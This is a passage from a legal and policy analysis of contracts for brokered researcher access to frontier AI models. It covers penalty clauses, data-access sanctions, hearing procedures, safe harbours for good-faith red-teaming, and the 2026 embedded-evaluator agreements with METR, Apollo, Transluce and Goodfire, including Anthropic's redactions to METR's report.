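The parties to a contract can agree on financial penalties and loss of access. Their contract can also trigger professional consequences, but it usually cannot dictate them. For example, a university can promise to investigate every breach the broker reports, but its employment rules will determine whether a postdoc responsible for a breach keeps the job. Cleveland State dismissed Bryan Pesta after its own inquiry, and NIH's agreement did not require the dismissal.

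A contract cannot create a crime, so a clause warning that "unauthorised use is a criminal offence" is true only if a legislature has made it one. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police officer had searched a licence-plate database in return for money. The US Supreme Court held that this did not break the main federal hacking statute, because the officer was entitled to use the database, whatever the purpose. A postdoc who runs an unapproved experiment on a model that the broker has opened to them has probably not committed that crime either. Selling the developer's trade secrets, however, can carry up to ten years in prison under federal law, whether or not the contract mentions it.

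### Fixed sums and when courts enforce them

*Liquidated damages* are a sum, fixed in the contract, that a party must pay for a specified breach. The claimant does not have to prove its loss, which is useful when the breach exposes a secret whose value is hard to agree on. But the fixed sum normally also limits what the claimant can recover. If the contract sets $1 million for a leak that costs the developer $40 million, the developer normally recovers only $1 million.

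Courts refuse to enforce a fixed sum that they regard as a penalty. For about a century, English courts asked whether the sum was a "genuine pre-estimate of loss" or a threat to deter a breach. The UK Supreme Court replaced that test in *Cavendish Square Holding BV v Talal El Makdessi* (2015). HSF Kramer's *Supreme Court rewrites English law rule on penalties* (2015) explains that a clause now fails only if it is "out of all proportion" to the claimant's legitimate interest in seeing the contract performed.

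The court decided two appeals together and upheld the terms in both. Talal El Makdessi had sold a controlling stake in an advertising group, broken a promise not to compete with it, and stood to lose tens of millions of dollars in deferred payments. Barry Beavis was charged £85 for overstaying a two-hour limit in a free car park. According to Mondaq's *Cavendish Square Holding BV v Makdessi*, the parking charge went beyond recovering any loss, but it protected legitimate interests in keeping spaces available for shoppers and funding the scheme, and was no higher than necessary.

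American law ties fixed sums more closely to compensation. The usual rule, set out in the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary by the American Law Institute, is that a fixed sum must be reasonable in light of the anticipated or actual loss and the difficulty of proving that loss. States apply this differently. California courts generally judge the sum by the circumstances when the parties signed, whereas Texas courts may also refuse to enforce a sum that turns out to be far above the actual loss.

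Suppose the contract sets damages of $500,000 for deliberately lending a login, and a postdoc lends one to a friend, who looks around for ten minutes. The developer loses a few hours of engineers' time. In deciding whether to enforce the clause, an English court could consider the developer's interest in knowing who is using a dangerous model, which is worth much more than those hours. An American court would be more likely to strike the clause down, unless the developer could show that $500,000 had been a reasonable forecast of the harm from lent logins.

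Under the English rule, a sum is also more likely to be enforceable if well-advised parties of similar bargaining power negotiated it. Clifford Chance's *Landmark Supreme Court decision* (2015) notes that the court applied a "strong initial presumption" that such parties are the best judges of what is legitimate. This presumption would help a developer that had bargained with a large university, but it would help much less against a small college that had to accept the broker's template or go without access.

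Fixed sums are best suited to frequent, modest breaches that cost somebody time. Failure to confirm deletion, which UK Biobank has struggled with at hundreds of institutions, is a good candidate. For the invented case, the clause might say:

> If the University has not certified destruction of the Protected Material within 30 days after the Project ends, it shall pay the Broker $500 for each further week, up to $10,000. This sum covers the Broker's administrative costs of the delay but not loss caused by a Leak.

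The broker could justify $500 with a rough record of the hours its staff spend chasing universities. The last sentence prevents the university from arguing that $10,000 is all it owes if the undeleted material later leaks.

### X's charge for collecting posts in bulk

The social media company X has a well-known fixed charge that affects researchers, though its terms are a direct contract with users, not a brokered agreement. Anyone who breaks the terms while accessing more than a million posts in 24 hours owes $15,000 per million posts, according to ConductAtlas' *Liquidated Damages for Excessive Post Access*, which quotes the clause in full. Anyone who induces or knowingly helps someone else to do this is also liable, and X can demand the whole sum from either of them.

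According to ConductAtlas' summary, *X Terms of Service*, the terms that took effect on 9 October 2026 still included the charge. X's own list of that month's changes, *Updates to our Terms of Service* (2026), covers disputes, class actions and responsibility for content, and does not mention the charge.

X introduced the fixed-charge clause in November 2024. The Knight Institute (2024), a free-speech centre at Columbia University, linked it to X's failed lawsuit against the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that had collected public posts for its research. A federal court had dismissed the case, partly because of problems with the damages that X claimed. With a fixed charge, X would not have to prove its loss in future cases.

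X's charge for wrongly collecting posts works out at 1.5 cents per post, but it does not apply below a million posts a day. A researcher who wrongly collected ten million posts in one day would owe $150,000. Collecting them evenly over eleven days would still be a breach, but the researcher would owe no charge. The clause therefore looks more like a deterrent to fast collection than an estimate of X's loss. X could reply that it sells bulk access, so the charge stands in for a fee the researcher avoided.

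X's users agree that the sum is "a reasonable estimate of our damages" and "not a penalty", but a court can look beyond that wording to what the clause does. X also reserves every other remedy, including further damages. Some American courts distrust a clause that guarantees the claimant a minimum and lets it prove more, because such a clause doesn't fix the damages.

Texas law governs X's terms for most users outside Europe. For users in the European Union and the United Kingdom, X has chosen Irish law, and Ireland's Court of Appeal declined in 2018 to replace the older English test for penalties with the one in *Cavendish*. *Cavendish* might therefore not govern a British university's dispute with X. The parties to a brokered agreement with universities in several countries should agree on the governing law before they set the sums payable for breach.

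### Criminal penalties behind statistics and health data

Researchers can go to prison for breaching some of the statutes that govern official statistics and health data. In the United States, the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act (CIPSEA) protects information that people give to federal agencies for statistical purposes. The current text is in GovInfo's *Title 44—Public Printing and Documents*. The penalty applies to an agency's officers, employees and agents who have sworn to observe the Act's limits and willfully make a disclosure they know is prohibited.

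An agency can designate an outside researcher as an agent by contract, which can make the researcher subject to a criminal penalty created by Congress. The penalty clause covers only disclosure, so a sworn researcher who looked up a neighbour's income out of curiosity and told nobody would break the rules but not face that penalty.

In Britain, the Statistics and Registration Service Act 2007 covers personal information held by the UK Statistics Authority. The Digital Economy Act 2017 covers personal information that public bodies share for accredited research, and penalises anyone who knowingly or recklessly discloses it unlawfully. UK Data Service's *Licence compliance policy* (2026) reports that the Office for National Statistics has promised to seek prosecution for all breaches of the 2007 Act, except for accidental disclosures that the researcher reports and cases where the researcher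 clearly had a reasonable belief that the disclosure was lawful. Mandatory training is meant to rule out the second exception.

Data use agreements for Medicare, the US health insurance programme mainly for older people, are issued by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) and cite several statutes. The agreement for files that identify patients, reproduced in ResDAC's *Instructions for completing the RIF Data Use Agreement (DUA)* (2026), requires the university to acknowledge four criminal provisions. So does CMS's *Limited Data Set (LDS) Data Use Agreement (DUA)*, which took effect on 11 August 2026 and covers files without direct identifiers.

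Neither agreement states the penalty amounts. An older form, CMS (2010), listed them, and a statute quoted in the Social Security Administration's *Disclosure of Information in Possession of Agency* gives the current figure for one of them.

| Statute | What it punishes | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| CIPSEA (US) | Willful disclosure of confidential statistical information by a sworn employee or agent | 5 years in prison, a $250,000 fine, or both |
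| Statistics and Registration Service Act 2007 (UK) | Unlawful disclosure of personal information held for official statistics | 2 years, a fine, or both |
| Digital Economy Act 2017 (UK) | Knowing or reckless disclosure of personal information shared for research | 2 years, a fine, or both |
| Social Security Act, section 1106(a) (US) | Unauthorised disclosure of Medicare information | 5 years, or $10,000 for each violation, or both |
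| Privacy Act (US) | Obtaining records under false pretences | $5,000 fine |
| 18 U.S.C. 641 (US) | Stealing or misappropriating government property | 10 years, a fine, or both (1 year if it is worth $1,000 or less) |

The fourth Medicare provision protects records of treatment for drug and alcohol problems, and since 2020 it has carried the same penalties as HIPAA. If one leak exposes thousands of patients, the penalty could depend heavily on the phrase "for each occurrence" in the Social Security Act, and a court would have to decide whether the leak was one occurrence or thousands.

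No statute appears to make it a crime to break the access protocol for research on AI models, and a broker that wants such an offense would have to ask a legislature to create it. A broker can still list the hacking and trade secret laws in its user rules, as the Medicare agreements list their statutes. It should include the maximum sentences, because a penalty is unlikely to deter a researcher who hasn't been told what it is.

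### Losing access to data

Even without the criminal statutes, the Medicare agreements would give the government strong enforcement powers. If CMS has a "reasonable belief" that an unauthorised use may have occurred, the university must stop using all the files covered by the agreement while CMS investigates. CMS can demand a report, a corrective plan and the return or destruction of the data. The university must pay the costs of any breach of patients' information in its care, including the cost of notifying the patients.

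For identifiable files, CMS may also refuse to release any more data to the university. The 2010 form said the refusal would last "for a period of time to be determined by CMS", but the current agreement does not mention a period. The limited data set agreement has no provision for refusing further data, though CMS could presumably still turn down the next request.

The UK Data Service, a publicly funded archive of social and economic data, is more specific. Its policy of 28 January 2026 offers retraining, suspensions of four, six or twelve months, a permanent ban from its most sensitive data, and a permanent ban from everything. It can also refer the matter to the organisation that supplied the data. Because the Economic and Social Research Council (ESRC) funds the service as well as much of British social science, the penalties can include losing access to the council's grants. The policy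 gives these examples for serious breaches:

| Breach | Researcher's access to data | Institution's access to data | Researcher's ESRC funding | Institution's ESRC funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trying to identify people in less sensitive ("safeguarded") data | Permanent suspension | 1-year suspension | Permanent ban | 5-year ban |
| Breaking the secure environment's security rules | Temporary or permanent suspension | 1-year suspension | Ban of up to 5 years | 1-year ban |
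| Sharing highly sensitive ("controlled") data with unauthorised people | Permanent suspension | 5-year suspension | Permanent ban | 5-year ban |

In setting a penalty, the UK Data Service considers what leaked and how widely, whether the researcher intended the breach, any past breaches, and the penalties in comparable cases. Promptly reporting an accidental breach may reduce the penalty. For safeguarded data, the service will not consider how a suspension affects the researcher's other commitments, such as a contract to deliver a study.

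A model broker could copy the suspensions immediately, but to copy the funding bans it would need the agreement of a research funder, which would probably want its own say in whether the researcher had done anything wrong. The broker could more easily get the university's consent to notify the researcher's funder and any other broker of a proven breach.

### Exclusion and fines under the European Health Data Space

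The European Health Data Space regulation gives an intermediary the powers of a public authority. Each EU country will have at least one health data access body, which issues permits to researchers and arranges for them to use health records in a secure environment. Inside Privacy's *European Health Data Space Governance, Enforcement and Timelines* explains that the body can revoke a permit and exclude a user from the system for up to five years. It can also notify its counterparts in other countries of these penalties, so an excluded researcher cannot simply apply in another country.

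The body can also fine users. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4 per cent of annual worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, according to the law firm PLMJ. For any organisation with a turnover below €500 million, the maximum is therefore €20 million. Under the regulation, this maximum applies only to the worst breaches, such as trying to re-identify patients or taking personal data out of the secure environment. The maximum for other breaches is half as much.

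No one has yet faced these penalties, because most of the rules on research access apply only from March 2029. The countries are still working out how to use the penalties. The *Guideline on fees and penalties* (2026) from TEHDAS2, an EU-backed project preparing for the new system, drew on survey responses from 11 countries and tells the access bodies to keep penalties proportionate to the breach.

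A private broker could adopt the five-year limit on exclusion, and probably should, since a permanent ban gives the excluded party no reason to reform. A broker has no power to impose fines, but its contract could set a fixed sum for breach, which a court might refuse to enforce.

### How large a penalty would deter misuse

The economist Gary Becker argued in 1968 that a person considering a crime compares the gain with the punishment multiplied by the chance of being caught. Suppose misuse is worth $50,000 to a postdoc and the broker detects one case in ten. A penalty of *F* then has an expected cost of 0.1 × *F*, which exceeds $50,000 only when *F* is above $500,000.

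The penalty needed falls slightly if a postdoc who is caught must also hand back the $50,000. Postdocs who misuse access then keep the money nine times in ten, for an average gain of $45,000, so the penalty on top of repayment must exceed $450,000. Better detection would lower the penalty much further, to just above $100,000 even without repayment if the broker caught half of all misuse. Criminologists have generally found that the chance of being caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment, which is another reason to spend money on monitoring first.

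The calculation leaves out inability to pay. A postdoc with $40,000 in savings cannot lose $500,000. Even if detection were certain, they would be $10,000 better off after losing all their savings, unless they also had to return the proceeds. A huge sum in the contract would look severe but achieve little, like the uncapped indemnity from a broker with $13 million.

The threat to a researcher's career can deter misuse even without a fine. If dismissal and a permanent ban would cost the postdoc $600,000 in future earnings, a one-in-ten chance of detection has an expected cost of $60,000, which exceeds the gain. But this threat would not deter a postdoc who has decided to leave research and has a job waiting elsewhere. Financial losses may also fail to deter researchers who act out of curiosity or for a political cause, because they may not be thinking about money at all. Careless researchers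 don't weigh the consequences.

Penalties can also fall on honest researchers by mistake. Suppose 1,000 researchers use the broker and two of them misuse the model each year. Monitoring catches one case of misuse in ten, but each year it also leads to wrong findings against one honest researcher in 200. On average, about five innocent researchers would be punished each year and one guilty researcher every five years, a ratio of about 25 to one. At $500,000 each, the wrongful penalties would total about $2.5 million a year. Honest researchers would have good reason to stay away, particularly from attack research that resembles misuse.

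The penalty rule could also make the $500,000 difficult to recover. The sum is ten times the gain because the broker detects only one breach in ten, but a court would compare it with the loss from the single breach before it. If the developer had lost only $50,000, an American court would probably call the rest a penalty. An English court could accept deterrence as a legitimate interest, but would still ask whether the sum was extravagant, especially if the payer was a junior researcher who had clicked through the broker's terms.

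Loss of access and damage to a career are therefore more useful threats against the postdoc than a large fixed sum. Neither figure in this example comes from real cases. The UK Data Service's policy and the Medicare agreements list penalties but don't report how often they are imposed, so a broker cannot use these documents to estimate how many breaches go unnoticed. The broker could help later brokers by publishing an annual count of alerts, proven breaches and penalties, without names.

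### Banning the whole university

An institution-wide ban threatens a party with more to lose. A university that could lose access for all its staff has reason to train them, close old accounts and question a project that has drifted from its original purpose. It can also see things the broker can't, such as a postdoc working alone at night on a machine nobody else uses. Senior academics will complain to the research office if a colleague's sloppiness threatens their own work, and this may be more effective than a letter from a broker.

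Under the UK Data Service's policy, if one researcher shares controlled data, the university can lose access to the ESRC's data services and funding for five years. This could hurt colleagues who had no part in the breach, such as an economist who has never used the secure environment. The university may present mitigating circumstances, but the table of penalties does not require it to have been at fault.

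Under CMS's policy guide, a university that neither closes nor extends an agreement for identifiable Medicare files within 30 days of its expiry cannot extend its other agreements or sign new ones until it resolves the problem. This is harsh on another researcher there whose own agreement expires that month. But unlike a five-year ban, the penalty ends as soon as somebody fixes the original mistake, so the university has good reason to fix it quickly.

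Large universities also face more risk because they have more researchers. Suppose each researcher has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious breach in any year. A university with five researchers has about a 0.5 per cent chance of at least one breach, and a university with 200 has about an 18 per cent chance. The larger university could be banned far more often even if it is just as careful.

Bans can also discourage reporting, because a research office knows that disclosing a breach could end every project on campus. A reduced penalty for prompt reporting helps only if the office is confident of getting it, so the agreement should promise not to ban a university for a breach that it reported on time and did not cause.

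A ban from a broker would also be broader than one from a single developer, because it would cut off access to every developer that works through that broker. The fairer approach is to ban individuals for their own breaches and the university only for its own. The university's breaches would include ignoring a warning, certifying something false or leaving a former student's account open for months. If the broker is unsure who was at fault, it could stop the university from starting new projects while letting existing ones continue under closer monitoring.

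### Notice, evidence and appeal

A researcher accused of misuse needs to know the allegation, see the evidence and have a chance to respond. The European regulation requires the access body to notify the user of the suspected breach and hear their side before deciding on a penalty, and TEHDAS2 includes this procedure in its guidance.

When the danger is immediate, such as when session logs contain signs that the postdoc is attacking a hospital, the broker should suspend the account first and explain afterwards. But a temporary suspension can become a punishment if the investigation is slow. The Medicare agreements require a university to stop work during an investigation but set no deadline for finishing it. A postdoc on a one-year contract could lose most of the project before being cleared.

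The evidence of a breach will usually be transcripts and login records. The developer or the broker often holds these, so the accuser would choose which parts the researcher sees. The agreement should give the researcher the full record of their own sessions. If the developer wants to keep its detection methods secret, it could show them to an independent expert, who would summarise for the researcher what they prove.

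Researchers at the UK Data Service can appeal to its director or the director's nominee by showing that the decision was factually wrong or the penalty disproportionate. The director can remove, change or increase the penalty. The risk of an increase discourages hopeless appeals, but it may also discourage good ones from junior researchers. More seriously, the director cannot reconsider a penalty imposed by the organisation that owns the data. If a model broker copied that rule, a developer could avoid the broker's appeal process by imposing the ban itself.

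Developers' ordinary terms offer less recourse. Under OpenAI's terms, quoted in ConductAtlas' *Liquidated Damages Entitle X to Injunctive Relief*, a user who believes the company suspended their account in error can appeal by contacting its support team. That may be adequate for a customer who can switch to another chatbot, but a researcher about to publish an unflattering result would have reason to doubt that the company's staff could judge an alleged breach fairly.

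When the developer alleges a breach, none of the parties is an ideal judge. The developer knows the model best and may be right, but it has an interest in the outcome. The broker is more independent, but it depends on developers for business and may have vetted the postdoc itself. The university may want to protect the postdoc, or to sacrifice them to protect everyone else's access.

An independent panel would be better. The developer and the university could each choose one member, and those two could choose a chair with experience of security research. Disputes over a week's suspension do not justify the expense, so the panel should hear only serious cases. For the invented case, the clause might say:

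> The Broker may suspend an account at once on reasonable suspicion of Misuse, and shall give the Researcher and the University written reasons within two working days. The suspension ends after fifteen working days unless the Panel extends it. Only the Panel may impose a longer exclusion or find that a Researcher has committed Misuse.

A developer can reasonably object to being forced to serve a researcher it distrusts when its model can attack computer networks. The agreement could let it withhold its own model while the panel considers the case, and even afterwards. But its refusal alone should not result in a finding of misuse, a ban from other developers' models or a report to the postdoc's employer. Those consequences can affect the postdoc for years, so they should depend on what the panel finds.

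## Protection of researchers and their right to publish

A fair hearing protects a postdoc accused of misuse, but a postdoc who has followed every rule may also need protection, because accurate results can embarrass the developer. Suppose the postdoc in the invented case finds that the unreleased model breaks into simulated hospital networks in 60 per cent of attempts, and that a safeguard the developer has advertised stops almost none of them. Nobody is hurt and nothing leaks, but the developer would prefer that the results not be published.

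### What the developer can do

The developer could sue for breach of contract, disclosure of trade secrets or unauthorised access to its systems. Even a weak claim can stop a postdoc who cannot afford a lawyer from publishing.

A model provider could suspend a researcher's account in seconds, without going to court. In *Generative AI Has a Visual Plagiarism Problem* (2024), Gary Marcus and Reid Southen describe how Midjourney banned Southen, an artist who had used its image model to produce near-copies of film frames.

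It could withdraw or decline to renew the whole project's access without accusing anyone of wrongdoing. It could also block publication by refusing an approval that the contract requires or by redacting most of the report.

The contract needs separate promises about lawsuits and account closure, because a developer that has promised only not to sue can still close a researcher's account.

### What a safe harbour covers

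A *safe harbour* is a commitment not to take legal action over good-faith research within agreed limits. In their paper on embedded assessments, Charnock and colleagues treat it as a term of the contract between the developer and the evaluator.

Only the party that owns a legal claim can waive it. A safe harbour from the developer's claims therefore has to come from the developer, and the broker can waive only its own claims. If the developer contracts with the broker and the broker contracts separately with the researcher, the researcher also needs the right to enforce the developer's promise to the broker.

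Protection covers anything the researcher does in good faith that the approved protocol allows. "Good faith" should describe the purpose of the tests, not the tone of the researcher's report. Protection should lapse if the researcher knowingly leaves the protocol, keeps material that the agreement says to destroy, or demands money for staying quiet. It should continue after the project ends, because otherwise the developer could wait until then to sue.

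The safe harbour, like the rest of the agreement, does not bind outsiders. The hospital can still sue, as can a film studio whose pictures the model reproduces, and prosecutors can still bring charges. But a researcher with the developer's written permission has probably not broken hacking laws by accessing the developer's own computers, since those laws usually punish access without authority.

As Charnock and colleagues note, the US cybersecurity agency CISA recommends that organisations inviting reports of software flaws promise to treat good-faith research under their policies as authorised and not to pursue legal action over it. Since 2022 the US Justice Department has also told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the main hacking statute. The department can change that policy, and state and foreign prosecutors do not have to follow it.

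For the invented case, the clause might say:

> The Developer authorises Research that a Researcher carries out in good faith under the Protocol. It shall not sue the Researcher over that Research or suspend the Researcher's access because of the findings. This protection continues after the Project ends but does not cover acts that the Researcher knew were outside the Protocol. Each Researcher may enforce this clause.

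The word "knew" is meant to keep the safe harbour open to a postdoc who forgets a rule, but the first sentence of the clause should then expressly cover honest mistakes. The clause deliberately protects the researcher and not the university. If the developer promised not to bring "any claim over the Research", it might be unable to recover the university's $16 million share of the hospital's $40 million loss. A drafter who copies a generous safe harbour from a software company could accidentally cancel the whole division of liability.

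### From the 2024 proposal to current commitments

In March 2024, Longpre and colleagues proposed a legal safe harbour to protect good-faith evaluators and red teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) from lawsuits, and a technical one to protect them from account suspension. One way to provide the technical safe harbour was to let universities and other third parties admit researchers. The paper mainly concerned people studying public models under ordinary terms of use, without a negotiated contract.

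Legislation and regulation have not provided this protection. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend an exemption for AI safety research from the ban on circumventing digital locks. It thought the obstacles researchers described came largely from companies' terms and account bans, which an exemption would not remove. Experts at a joint Stanford, MIT and Princeton workshop called for legal protections for outside evaluators, according to CITP, Princeton's technology policy centre.

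Developers' commitments are clearest for conventional security research. OpenAI invites hackers "acting in good faith" to report vulnerabilities and rewards some of them through a bug bounty programme. This is useful to someone who finds a security flaw in a website, but it may not help a researcher who shows that a model gives dangerous advice, because the detailed rules of such a programme determine which tests it protects.

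Charnock and colleagues were still recommending an explicit safe harbour in September 2026, this time in the agreement with each evaluator. The agreement is a better place for it than a web page, which the developer can edit. A broker could include the same protection in its standard terms, so that researchers would not each have to negotiate it.

### The terms that "Embedded Assessments" recommends

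Charnock and colleagues wrote their terms for evaluators who work inside a developer's offices under a direct agreement, so a broker would have to adapt them.

They want evaluators to have the same *access rights* as the developer's senior staff doing similar work. The agreement should set this access before the assessment starts and include a procedure for requesting more, since nobody can predict every finding. They also recommend that the developer grant such requests unless it has a specific reason to refuse, which it should share. A postdoc studying one question needs much less access than an employee has, but the procedure would still be valuable because having to explain a refusal makes it harder for a developer to withhold access from a project it finds inconvenient.

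On *information handling*, they suggest security controls on devices and accounts, non-disclosure agreements, limits on taking copies away, and rules for storing, deleting or escrowing the evaluator's notes. They warn that an assessment loses independence if the developer has too much control over those notes. Escrow suits a brokered agreement well because the broker could keep the notes where neither side can alter them.

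Rotating evaluators, requiring them to disclose conflicts of interest, and imposing cooling-off periods, during which they may not take a job with the developer or a competitor, can help keep them independent. Nuclear regulation, bank supervision and auditing all have similar rules. However, rotation loses expertise, and cooling-off periods make recruitment harder. Postdocs would be very hard to recruit, because their contracts are short and AI companies are among their most likely next employers. For most postdocs, disclosure is probably enough.

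The recommended legal protection is a safe harbour that covers both testing within the agreed scope and reporting findings through the agreed process. If it covered only testing, a researcher could still face legal action for publishing the results.

*Compelled disclosure* happens when a court or another authority orders someone to hand over confidential material. Charnock and colleagues suggest that the evaluator notify the developer where the law allows, and seek a protective order or confidential treatment. The excerpts from evaluators' contracts in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) include a similar term, which also lets the other party to the contract take part in the proceedings. Journalists can also request a US public university's records under state law. Many of those laws exempt trade secrets, but the university should check whether its own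 state's law does before it receives the developer's documents.

The agreement should preserve existing legal rights to whistleblow and make exceptions to confidentiality so that people can use them. Individual evaluators should be able to report serious safety risks or wrongdoing to the authorities without retaliation from the developer or their own employer. Charnock and colleagues think this matters most when the agreement has no route for taking concerns to a government body, or when that route fails.

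Existing law does not fully protect researchers who report a dangerous model. A 2016 US statute protects a person who reveals a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but only to report a suspected violation of law, and a dangerous model may not violate any law. California's 2025 law on frontier AI protects certain employees of developers, but not a postdoc employed by a university. The contract should therefore name the officials to whom a researcher may report a serious danger, whether or not anyone has broken the law.

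### AEF-1

AEF-1 is the AI Evaluator Forum's standard on minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations. It covers evaluators' access, their independence from the developer, and how openly they can report. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the non-profit research lab Transluce says it will use AEF-1 to document its working conditions in its final report.

The standard is voluntary and binds a developer only if a contract incorporates it. Its main value is probably in allowing comparison. If every brokered project disclosed its conditions under the same headings, readers could see whether a developer gave its critics less access than it gave sympathetic researchers.

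The Forum has also set conditions for embedded evaluators. In Charnock and colleagues' summary, evaluators should keep full editorial control, disclose and manage conflicts of interest, and avoid significant commercial ties to the developer or payments that depend on the result. Transluce's pilot meets these conditions only in part. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI and has editorial control of its report, but it may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Even though Transluce discloses this restriction openly, it is hard to say that it has full editorial control.

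### The agreements of October and November 2026

Anthropic's arrangement with METR and OpenAI's with its four assessors are all direct agreements, without a broker.

Boero reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions (*Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic can require certain redactions, according to EconoTimes (*Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). The sources for the OpenAI terms are the evaluators' announcements, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, and passages that Mowshowitz quotes.

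| Agreement | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Six people with "employee-like" access, using company equipment and workspace | No veto, but some redactions |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Six people for four months, with selected models, training checkpoints, data and records | Two reports, with redaction of confidential information |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | Researchers who analyse the model's internals during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's staff, with some published |
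| OpenAI and METR | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Independent publication, with redaction of confidential information |
| OpenAI and Transluce | Six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one internal-only model | A report on released models, with redaction of non-public information |

Access at OpenAI is narrower than its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Two weeks after Altman's promise, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) called for "employee-equivalent access", which its pilot does not provide.

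Conversations with staff are the most contentious issue. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

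OpenAI dismissed staff in a dispute about communication with METR. Given that risk, a list of approved contacts for the evaluator has some merit, because the people on it know they may speak. But an employee with a concern who is not on the list must in effect tell the company before telling the evaluator. A brokered agreement could use a list for routine questions and let anyone raise a safety concern with the broker in confidence.

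Payment arrangements also differ. Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers its computing costs and supplies devices and a workspace. In 2025 OpenAI offered to pay all its outside assessors, with no payment contingent on results, and some declined. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Goodfire's arrangement is the most awkward. Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work, and points to a news report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion.

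Under Transluce's agreement, OpenAI must explicitly approve each embedded person and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems. Those are fair reasons to refuse someone, but a developer could stretch "conflict of interest" to exclude a critic. If a broker does the vetting, the developer should have to give the broker a written reason for any refusal.

OpenAI can redact the evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but it cannot redact a finding merely for being unfavourable. Apollo may publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. This keeps gossip out of the findings, but it also lets OpenAI keep out a true statement that only its own staff can confirm. Apollo can still tell readers that OpenAI declined to attest.

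OpenAI can also request a publication delay. A delay is sensible when a report describes a flaw that someone could exploit before the developer has fixed it. Security researchers often give software developers 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. A brokered agreement should set a maximum length for the delay and apply it only to the dangerous passages, because a postdoc with a one-year contract may need the paper to get the next job.

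Transluce's disputes with OpenAI go first to a contact there, then to executives and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If that does not resolve the dispute, Transluce can approach the committee directly, and the committee will receive the unredacted findings. This is much better than appealing to the project manager who made the decision, but the committee is still part of OpenAI, however independent it is of management.

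The right to disclose limits on access is the most encouraging feature of these agreements. Transluce will report what access it requested, what OpenAI declined and how that affected its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls such permissions "meta-transparency" rights and an essential part of the pilot.

These terms differ substantially from the contracts that OpenAI excerpted in November 2025. Those contracts required evaluators to submit any publication for written approval. They treated every output of an unreleased model and the terms of the agreement as confidential, so an evaluator would have needed permission to explain why its report contained little. The ban on publishing about internal-only models partly preserves one of the old restrictions and could hide Transluce's most important result.

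The published terms do not show who would pay after an accident. Neither Transluce's list of terms nor OpenAI's 2025 excerpts mention liability, indemnity, insurance or a safe harbour. OpenAI's published protocols have headings for scope, the secure environment, disputes, employee discussions, conflicts and publication, but none for liability. No full contract from any of the five arrangements appears to be public. The arrangements are therefore useful precedents for a broker's publication clause but offer almost no guidance on the $40 million.

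### Anthropic's redactions to METR's report

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, but METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted information.

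METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions. METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. It added that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

Readers learned METR's conclusion and that most of the best evidence was missing. That is much better than a report that looks complete despite its omissions, but outside readers could not check whether METR had interpreted the evidence correctly. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

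The same right did not stop METR from disagreeing with Anthropic. In a second report of the same day, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR could describe every redaction important to the review's conclusions.

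*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) gives an example of what outside access can add. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two. It considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but thought it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from the private figures for one leading indicator. The public statement was defensible, but a reader would hardly have guessed from it how close the figure was to two.

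The UK House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade asked Anthropic for the unredacted report on 27 November. Pip White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December, writing that the redacted material is highly commercially sensitive and "could accelerate other AI developers". White accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify, and called this a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

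Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, answered the same day. He recognised the case for keeping commercial secrets out of a publication, but argued that this was no reason to withhold them from a committee that would read them in confidence. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

Of the arguments made in this exchange, Byrne's is stronger, because White's reason concerns rival developers rather than members of parliament. Anthropic could reasonably worry that a committee's papers might leak, but White does not make that argument in the letter.

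A narrower redaction right might not have changed much. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed limiting redactions to information that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party. Evidence about how a company speeds up its research is commercially sensitive, so Anthropic could probably have removed nearly all of it under this proposal. A developer could no longer delete a conclusion because it is unwelcome, but could still delete commercially sensitive evidence that supports it.

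### The case for secrecy and the case for evidence

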